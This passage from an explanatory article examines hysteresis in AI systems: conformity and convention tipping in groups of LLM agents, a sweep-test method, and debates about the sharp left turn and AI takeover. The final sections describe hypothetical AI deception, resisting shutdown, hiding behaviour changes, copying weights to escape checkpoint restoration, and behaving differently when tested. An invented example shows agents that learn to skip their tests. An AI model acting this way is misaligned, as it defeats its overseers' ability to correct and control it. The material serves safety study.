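The researchers then added stubborn agents, which always support the same opinion. In one experiment with Gemma 3 27B, 35 stubborn agents joined the 50 ordinary ones and supported biological sex classification. The ordinary agents adopted this opinion and kept it after the stubborn agents left. In another, 225 stubborn agents opposed renewable energy. They shifted the group's opinion while they were present, but the group went back to supporting renewable energy after they left.

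The sweep test varied a control parameter z, the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, with a minus sign if the stubborn agents supported B. The researchers raised z from −0.6 (30 stubborn agents for B) to 0.6 (30 for A) and then lowered it again, starting each setting with the opinions left by the previous one. For the gender pair, the group switched at different values of z on the way up and on the way down, and with no stubborn agents it could hold either opinion.

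The same equation predicts where the switches occur. If the stubborn agents support B, an ordinary agent sees an average opinion of (m − z)/(1 + z) instead of m, where z is taken as positive here. With β = 1.5 and h = 0.1, and ignoring chance, a group of 50 that supports A switches to B when about ten stubborn agents oppose it. The group keeps opinion B after they leave, but two stubborn agents who support A are enough to switch it back.

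With h = 0.2, outside the region with two stable outcomes, the group tips at about 15 stubborn opponents and returns once only about seven remain, so the hysteresis loop closes before they have all left. A group that recovers after its opponents have gone may therefore still show hysteresis while some of them are present.

De Marzo and colleagues observed switching points that were, on average across the models and opinion pairs, close to the predicted ones. The loop may still include some delay, because they waited only 50 steps after each change in z before measuring. If a step is one agent's answer, as in their description of the main experiment, over a third of the agents would not yet have answered at the new setting. The runs in which the stubborn agents left permanently are better evidence that the effect lasts.

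### How far the conformity result extends

The agents only stated opinions. They had no task, gave no arguments and lost nothing by choosing badly, so the experiment does not show that a group would act against its leaning. The models were also limited, since "Gemini" was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning off and "ChatGPT" was GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning setting. More capable models may be at least as prone to the effect, because the larger model in each of three families tended to have the higher β, although the difference was large only for Qwen2.5.

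The S-shaped response appeared with all five prompts that the researchers tried, but small changes in wording shifted β and h enough that a pair could have two stable outcomes under one prompt and only one under another.

The leaning h comes from answers that agents gave after reading a list of opinions, so it may differ from what the same model would choose alone. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game where pairs of agents try to choose the same word. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Testing the claim that individually aligned agents form misaligned groups therefore also requires measuring each agent alone.

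A finite group can also leave the wrong opinion by chance. With β = 1.5 and h = 0.1, the usual approximation for escape times gives a wait of a few dozen rounds for 50 agents and about 60,000 rounds for 500, where a round is one answer per agent on average. Raising β to 2 increases the wait for 50 agents to about 20,000 rounds. The boundary h_c describes very large groups, and a small group near it may not stay trapped for long.

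If β fell as groups grew, larger groups would not be more firmly trapped. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) found that β fell with group size for most of the models tested, in some cases below 1, where this kind of hysteresis is impossible. In the 2026 study, β stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents for the three models tested, while the leaning tended to shrink. Larger groups of these newer models are therefore probably easier to trap.

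### Beliefs and conventions that outlast their supporters

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured a similar loop in groups of 30 agents deciding whether to believe a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. The researchers raised the share of zealots, agents that never gave up the belief, from zero to 40% and then lowered it back to zero. Once the whole group believed the forecast, it kept believing it even with no zealots left. For Qwen2.5-3B, the area of the loop was 0.067 for a forecast of 22 °C and 0.252 for an implausible 45 °C, because more zealots were needed to establish the less plausible belief.

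This is weaker evidence for hysteresis without individual memory. The prompt told each believer that it held the belief and asked whether to maintain or abandon it, so the agent's past position affected its answer. An agent that rarely abandons a belief would produce a hysteresis loop even if it ignored its peers. The instructions also described the agent as someone who tends to accept what enough trusted peers accept, which De Marzo and colleagues did not do.

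*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) also studies conventions with the same word-matching game, in which two agents meet at random, each picks a word, and both score if the words match. Each agent saw a record of its last three meetings, and a committed minority always used the same word. In groups of one DeepSeek model, a minority of 3% could replace one particular convention with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. If both changes require some committed agents, either convention can last without them, and the group's current word depends on its history. For some other pairs, one convention collapsed without any committed agents, so only the other could last.

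The committed agents could often stop promoting the new word before the whole group had changed, because the others had enough recent experience of it to finish the change themselves. If the committed agents stopped too early, the group sometimes settled on a third word that nobody had promoted. Each agent's short memory therefore helps the group complete the change, although the convention can last far longer than any agent's memory of three meetings.

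In the convention experiments and the conformity study, any agent could meet or observe any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They simulated 10,000 agents that each remembered five meetings, using response probabilities taken from four language models. In a network where a few agents had many more connections than the rest, the median minority needed to overturn a convention was 3% if its members were the best-connected agents, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they were the least connected. For most of the models, conventions were harder to overturn in fully connected groups than in networks with randomly placed minorities, but one model showed the opposite in one direction. The switching points from the conformity study therefore can't be applied directly to agents that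 see only some of the others.

Groups of agents can also respond abruptly in simulated markets. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that incentives either switched a group of frontier models to a different outcome or had no effect, and that the random seed could determine which of two outcomes occurred. This is consistent with a system that has two stable states, but showing hysteresis would require sweeping the incentives in both directions.

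### Exploring more, then less

Agents that learn from one another's behaviour can also get stuck as a group. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) analyses agents that gradually make rewarding actions more likely while still trying other actions. An exploration rate, which works like the temperature T in softmax, controls how much they explore. Each agent settles when its choices are the softmax response to what the other agents do.

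A single learner facing a partner with fixed behaviour has only one such resting point at each exploration rate, so a temporary rise in exploration has no lasting effect. Two learners can have several resting points, because each one's best response depends on the other's.

In their version of the Stag Hunt game, two agents get 3 each if both hunt a stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hares. An agent that hunts a stag alone gets 0, while its partner gets 2. Suppose both begin by hunting stags. As they explore more, each becomes a less reliable partner, which makes hunting a stag less worthwhile for the other. If they explore equally, the stag equilibrium disappears at a fold when the exploration rate T reaches about 0.36, even though each agent still hunts stags about 82% of the time just before the fold. When exploration falls back to zero, both hunt hares and get half their original payoff.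 Because the hare equilibrium exists at every exploration rate, no later change in exploration will bring them back to stags.

In another game, the same procedure improves the outcome, moving the agents from payoffs of 1 each to 1.5 and 1.8. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that the gain or loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the game, even if only one agent explores. When the two agents prefer different equilibria, the result can also depend on how much each explores and when.

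Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, proposed using such temporary changes deliberately. In their example, the first agent initially chose its first action 5% of the time. After they raised its temperature from 1 until only one equilibrium remained, then lowered it back to 1, the agent chose that action 99.7% of the time. The total payoff rose. From the payoffs in the example, the first agent's average rises from about 4.2 to 7.3, but the second's falls from about 3.3 to 1.5.

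Taxes can have the same effect as exploration, because scaling down an agent's payoffs makes its choices more random. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, showed that gradually introducing taxes and then removing them can leave both players better off, and that in some cases every small step benefits both. They also warned that a small disturbance could drop a group near a fold to a worse equilibrium, where it would remain after the disturbance ended. It may therefore be worth accepting a somewhat lower payoff to stay away from the fold.

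## Which AI systems can show hysteresis, and how to test for it

A group of agents can store its history in what its members are doing now. Other AI systems store theirs in text, weights or the outside world, and some store none. The table shows where each kind of system could store its history and what a sweep of θ should therefore show.

| System | Where history could be stored | What a sweep should show | Basis |
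|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that searches afresh and can switch freely | Nowhere | Any jump happens at the same θ on both legs | Only inferred, from the mathematics |
| Single call to a fixed model | Nowhere, if θ includes the whole context | The same probabilities on both legs | Built in by design |
| Long conversation | Transcript | A gap between the legs while old text remains | Measured, though not in a full sweep |
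| Agent with persistent memory | Notes, files, databases | A gap that can outlast the conversation | Measured |
| Model in continued training | Weights | A gap that more training may or may not close | Measured in small networks, uncertain in large language models |
| Model retrained from scratch | Training data only | Jumps, but no gap on average if the data are the same | Only inferred |
| Group of agents | The members' current behaviour | A gap, if members follow each other strongly enough | Measured |
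| Agent whose acts change the world | Environment | Changed behaviour that lasts as long as the changes do | Only inferred |

Designers can also add hysteresis deliberately, for example with a dead band. The way a sweep is run can also change which row a system belongs in. When Pollanen trained models at 13 values of β, each run started from a fresh copy of the base model. This could reveal abrupt changes but not hysteresis, so testing for hysteresis required a separate comparison of two training paths.

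Most products belong in several rows at once. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent with two equations, which in simplified form are

action = π(x, R(M, x), g)

next M = U(M, x, action, feedback).

Here x is the current input, M the memory, R the part of M the agent retrieves, g the agent's goals and U the rule for updating M. History can affect the action through M only if U stores something that later appears in R. For a coding agent, Kaplanski says the state may include tool logs, patches, summaries, pinned requirements and recent files. A sweep of such an agent could reveal a hysteresis loop without showing which of these caused it.

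### Running the sweep

An experimenter first needs a parameter θ that can be raised and lowered while everything else stays fixed. It could be the size of a bonus for speed or the share of an agent's work that a reviewer checks. The range has to extend beyond both switching points, or the experiment will miss the loop. The model version must also stay the same, because an update between the upward and downward sweeps could look like hysteresis.

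Testing an agent can change it, since every test question adds to its transcript and perhaps to its notes. Because the agent is software, the experimenter can avoid this by copying it at each θ. They can test and then discard the copy, and continue the sweep with the original.

To choose how long to hold each value of θ, the experimenter can put two agents with opposite histories at an extreme θ where only one behaviour should be stable, and count the steps until they act alike. Each hold should last several times that long. However, agents settle more slowly near a fold, so a hold that is long enough at the extremes may be too short in the middle.

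A second, slower sweep helps distinguish hysteresis from lag. If the agent only lags behind θ, holding each value four times as long should shrink the gap between the upward and downward legs to about a quarter or less. A gap that levels off well above zero is evidence of hysteresis, although an even slower sweep might close it if the agent sometimes switches by chance. Most published loops lack this check. For example, De Marzo and colleagues ran three cycles in the conformity experiment, all at the same speed.

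The return leg of a sweep always comes later, when the agent has a longer transcript, more notes or more training. If this ageing alone changes the agent's behaviour, the second leg will differ from the first whichever way θ moved first. Starting half of the sweeps from the top of the range distinguishes ageing from hysteresis. With hysteresis, the falling leg stays on the same side of the rising leg in both kinds of sweep, whereas with ageing the legs swap sides. Pollanen's two training paths were of unequal length and had no such control.

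Language models' outputs also vary when nothing has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this by running each combination of model and prompt 20 or 30 times, including exact repeats at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. A sweep needs a similar baseline and many repetitions. Each sweep should count as one observation, because the answers within it share a transcript or a set of notes and may all err in the same direction. In the *Layered Mutability* pilot, 30 comparisons came from only three random seeds, so Tallam widened the confidence intervals by a factor of about 1.6.

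Wu and Huang divide each loop's area by the agent's starting performance and by the range of θ, so that they can compare loops of different kinds. The four existing memory systems they tested scored between 0.086 and 0.207, and CrystalMem scored 0.010. Unlike the signed area described earlier, this score is positive even when the legs differ only by chance.

Running several cycles on the same agent also helps, because a loop that shifts from cycle to cycle would suggest that the agent is still learning or ageing during the sweep. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) contrasts a device whose loop shifts and deforms in this way with an ideal memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on its past. According to the same paper, a loop indicates memory but does not measure how much there is or how long it lasts.

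### Finding the store that carries the loop

To locate the memory that causes the hysteresis, the experimenter picks a θ at which the agent behaves differently on the two legs and makes several copies of the agent from the falling leg. The experimenter then replaces one store in each copy (the conversation, the saved notes, the weights, or the files and accounts the agent can alter) with its counterpart from the rising leg. If replacing the notes brings back the rising-leg behaviour, the notes held that memory.

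Replacing a store is better than deleting it, because deleting notes also shortens the context and removes facts the agent needs for its work. But replacing one store at a time can miss a memory kept in two places, such as a habit recorded in both the notes and the conversation, because either copy may be enough to preserve it. The experimenter should therefore also run the test in reverse, putting one falling-leg store at a time into a copy of the rising-leg agent.

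All the numbers in this example are invented. A coding agent keeps notes between tasks, and θ is its bonus for finishing quickly, as a percentage of its score. Ten such agents each do 80 tasks at every value of θ, and the experimenter measures how often they skip their tests in the last 20.

| Speed bonus θ | Skips tests, θ rising | Skips tests, θ falling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
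| 0 | 4% | 6% | 2 |
| 10 | 6% | 38% | 32 |
| 20 | 14% | 70% | 56 |
| 30 | 62% | 86% | 24 |
| 40 | 92% | 92% | 0 |

The average gap over the range, which is the loop's area divided by 40, is 28 points. It was 38 points with 20 tasks at each value and 26 with 320. If the gap came only from delay, it would have shrunk from 38 points to about 10 and then to about 2 as the number of tasks increased, so most of this loop is hysteresis. The ten agents' gaps at θ = 20 have a standard deviation of 12 points, so the 95% confidence interval for their mean is about 47 to 65 points.

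By the time the agents finish their tasks at θ = 20 on the way down, they have done 560 tasks, compared with 240 on the way up. The experimenter therefore keeps some control agents at 20 once they reach it. After 560 tasks, these agents skip their tests 17% of the time, so having done more tasks explains about 3 of the 56 points.

| What the falling-leg agent receives from the rising-leg agent at θ = 20 | Skips tests |
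|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Conversation | 66% |
| Saved notes | 20% |
| Weights | 70% |
| Code files | 62% |
| All four | 14% |

The notes account for most of the loop. Replacing the weights has no effect because nobody trained the agent during the sweep. The separate reductions add up to 62 points instead of 56 because some of what the agent wrote in its notes is also visible in the code. In the reverse test, giving the rising-leg agent the other agent's notes raises its rate from 14% to 61%. To get the tests back, a developer could replace the notes and leave the bonus at 20, or keep the notes and cut the bonus almost to zero.

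### Loops that come from the measurement

Even a well-run sweep can mislead if it measures behaviour poorly. The Layered Mutability pilot measured each answer's distance from a control answer, but did not subtract the distance normally found between two separate answers to the same question. For GPT-4o-mini, the average edit distance from the control was 0.829 with the edited self-description and memories, and 0.759 after the revert, so about 90% of the change appeared to survive. If two control answers typically differed by 0.70, a figure invented here for illustration, the surviving share would be (0.759 − 0.70)/(0.829 − 0.70), or 46%. If they differed by 0.75, it would be 11%. This kind of false positive looks like a large effect of about the same size in every condition.

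An agent that never changed can also count as not having recovered. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* defines recovery as the agent's mood rising above zero after its lowest point. The agent version with no stored mood stayed near zero throughout the conversation, so it counted as not recovering in any of its five runs. The version with the strongest inertia got the same result because its mood had stayed low. An experimenter should check that the behaviour moved away from its baseline before testing whether it came back.

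Old text can affect a model for reasons unrelated to the θ of interest. Shnaidman checked several of these in the experiments on pressure from a user. Neutral conversation produced a gap of −0.007, which rules out length as the cause. When Shnaidman shuffled the answer options after the pressure, models tended to choose the same wrong answer under its new letter, so they had not merely formed a habit of choosing "B". Mentioning the false answer without the same pressure produced gaps of 0.046 to 0.165, compared with 0.303 for pressure from the user, so exposure alone might explain up to about half of the effect, but not all of it.

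### From an abrupt switch to a permanent one

Some fears about advanced AI combine an abrupt change with an irreversible one. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. As an AI system becomes more capable, a different policy can become the best one all at once.
2. Real systems follow the best policy.
3. Once a system has switched, restoring the earlier conditions will not switch it back.
4. The first switch may therefore be the last chance to correct the system.

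The first premise is right about what can happen, since the cyclist's best line did jump this way as skill grew. We can't determine from the mathematics how often real policies tie for best, or whether the policy that takes over would be dangerous.

The second premise is doubtful. Training is a local search, so a model may keep an old policy long after a better one exists, or never find the better one. This could delay a dangerous switch, but it could equally leave a model stuck in a bad policy after developers have corrected the reward.

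The third premise does not follow from the first, and the second makes it harder to defend. If a system always follows the best policy for its present capability, and its earlier actions don't affect its payoffs or options, then lowering its capability brings the earlier policy back, as it did for the cyclist. The third premise therefore requires some lasting effect of earlier behavior, and whether that effect can be undone depends on where it is stored. Deleting the transcript removes a habit stored there, and restoring a checkpoint reverses a change in the weights, but a change in the world, like the successful defection in the earlier thought experiment, may be impossible to undo.

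The conclusion also requires that nobody can reset the store. This assumption is most plausible for the environment and least plausible for a conversation, which anyone can close.

### The sharp left turn

The best-known prediction of an abrupt change in advanced AI is the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares expects that some AI system will become able to master fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering. He expects that its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intended, will not extend to these fields.

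Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains its systems to follow goals stated in English and to let operators remove them from games. Everything goes well until the turn, when a system's training to reason accurately still works but its training to accept shutdown fails. The system begins to avoid being shut down and deceives people when that helps.

The proposed reason is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think effectively. Soares compares good reasoning to an "attractor well" into which learning systems slide. Good reasoning doesn't determine what a system uses it for, and nothing pulls the system's goals equally strongly towards human preferences. The supporting analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction but produced people who invented contraception. Soares adds that a sharp left turn doesn't require an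 AI that rewrites itself, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

*Sharp Left Turn*, a later defence of the idea, argues that many readers miss this mechanism and think the claim is only that capabilities generalize further than alignment. The mechanism differs from a tie between two policies. It concerns what learning tends to produce, so it could operate in a system that never optimizes perfectly.

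However, the attractor well explains only why a system would change, not why it couldn't change back. A model's position in the well is determined by its weights, so developers who have kept an earlier checkpoint can restore it. Irreversibility begins when the system resists shutdown, because by then it is also affecting the world and its operators' beliefs, and restoring the weights does not reverse those effects.

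Steven Byrnes's 2025 review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, gives a version of the claim in which the state is easier to see. Byrnes attributes human progress to a loop in which people generate ideas, select the ones that make sense and build on them. This loop has transformed what people do, even though human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years. An AI that ran the same loop without human help would keep moving itself into situations its designers had not foreseen. Its accumulated knowledge would also be a memory in the sense used here. Cutting its computing power would slow it down without removing what it had learned.

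Byrnes also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. People can have firm preferences about things nobody knows how to do. Someone with no idea how to make a dangerous virus can still oppose making one, and an AI that learned this preference could apply it long after its skills had outgrown ours. Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. The optimists' argument is stronger if humans check each step of the AI's learning, and weaker if the AI develops new ideas and options on its own. Byrnes concludes on a mostly pessimistic note but suggests some approaches that might work.

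### Continuity and the first critical try

Critics of the sharp left turn often argue that capability will grow continuously. *Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes a step from a very steep slope. A slope has systems in between, such as a model that has begun to deceive people but is still bad at it. Developers who kept testing for deception could notice the trend, learn which remedies work and slow down or stop. AI could still be unsafe under continuous growth, according to the essay, because people could end up powerless in a world they no longer understood even if developers aligned each system almost perfectly.

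One commenter on the essay imagines an algorithm that goes from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. Its progress is continuous but too fast for anyone to use the intermediate systems. The commenter expects the real transition to take perhaps a year or two, and thinks even that would be too short to solve hard safety problems, with competition making a pause impossible. The essay's author replies that developers with sensible oversight could still stop near human level, particularly if earlier accidents had made the danger clear.

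An agent's behaviour can jump even when its capability grows continuously. An agent that strictly follows the best policy may give no sign of changing until two policies tie. An agent that chooses between honesty and deception by softmax gives more warning. If deception's payoff is 5T below honesty's, where T is the temperature, the agent deceives in about 0.7% of trials. At 2T below, the rate is about 12%. Repeated tests could therefore show that a switch is approaching, provided the system doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a test.

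The dispute resumed over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("foom" is slang for an extremely fast rise in AI capability) collects reviewers' objections. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that the right question is whether humans can align a system slightly below human level, then use its help to align the next one, and so on. Similarly, Clara Collier argues that if progress is continuous, even if it is fast, we should have more than one attempt.

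One participant in that discussion argues that a sudden takeover would not require a leap in capability. Earlier systems may have been willing to take control but lacked the opportunity. The first version that could succeed would then be the first real test of all the previous safety work, and humanity would not get a second chance if it failed. In the terms used here, a small increase in capability makes takeover better than cooperation, so the system switches abruptly, and the switch is irreversible because takeover changes the world permanently. This argument is coherent, but it depends on the system having such an aim and hiding it through every earlier test. Another participant objects that scheming is only an assumption.

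In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but rejects a claim often conflated with this one, that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. For example, researchers can already study toy versions of alignment failures. Christiano still thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup with little opportunity to resist. In this view, the main difficulty is institutional, because nothing forces companies to solve alignment before they build powerful systems.

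Researchers can use sweep tests to find out in advance whether a contained agent's transcript, notes or weights keep it in a bad policy, and to practise resetting them. They can't learn as much about the last row of the table. A sandbox is safe because it prevents the lasting changes to the outside world that would make a real failure permanent.

### If nobody turns capability down

A critic can accept that lowering θ can reverse a jump and still think this is of little practical use, because θ will only ever go up. People seldom make an AI system less capable once they depend on it, and a company that did so could lose customers to competitors. A sufficiently capable system may also prevent its operators from doing this. If it expects them to restore an old checkpoint, it has a reason to hide the change in its behaviour, copy its weights elsewhere or make itself too useful to withdraw.

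Developers do sometimes reverse a change. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, although this is little evidence about a system that could resist. Developers can also vary a θ other than capability, because whether takeover is the best policy also depends on the system's permissions, how closely people monitor it and what it could gain by cooperating. If a new ability makes a harmful policy slightly better than a harmless one, tighter permissions can reverse the ranking while the ability remains. A memoryless agent would then switch back, just as it would if it had lost the ability.

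The point about resistance is correct for a system that has already secured its position. But on that argument, the switch becomes irreversible because of what the system does afterwards, and those actions take time and access. Suppose a system would need a week of undetected work to copy its weights to a computer that its developers don't control. If the developers check its behaviour every day and can restore a checkpoint the system can't alter, they can still undo the switch, but if they check only once a month, it may be permanent.
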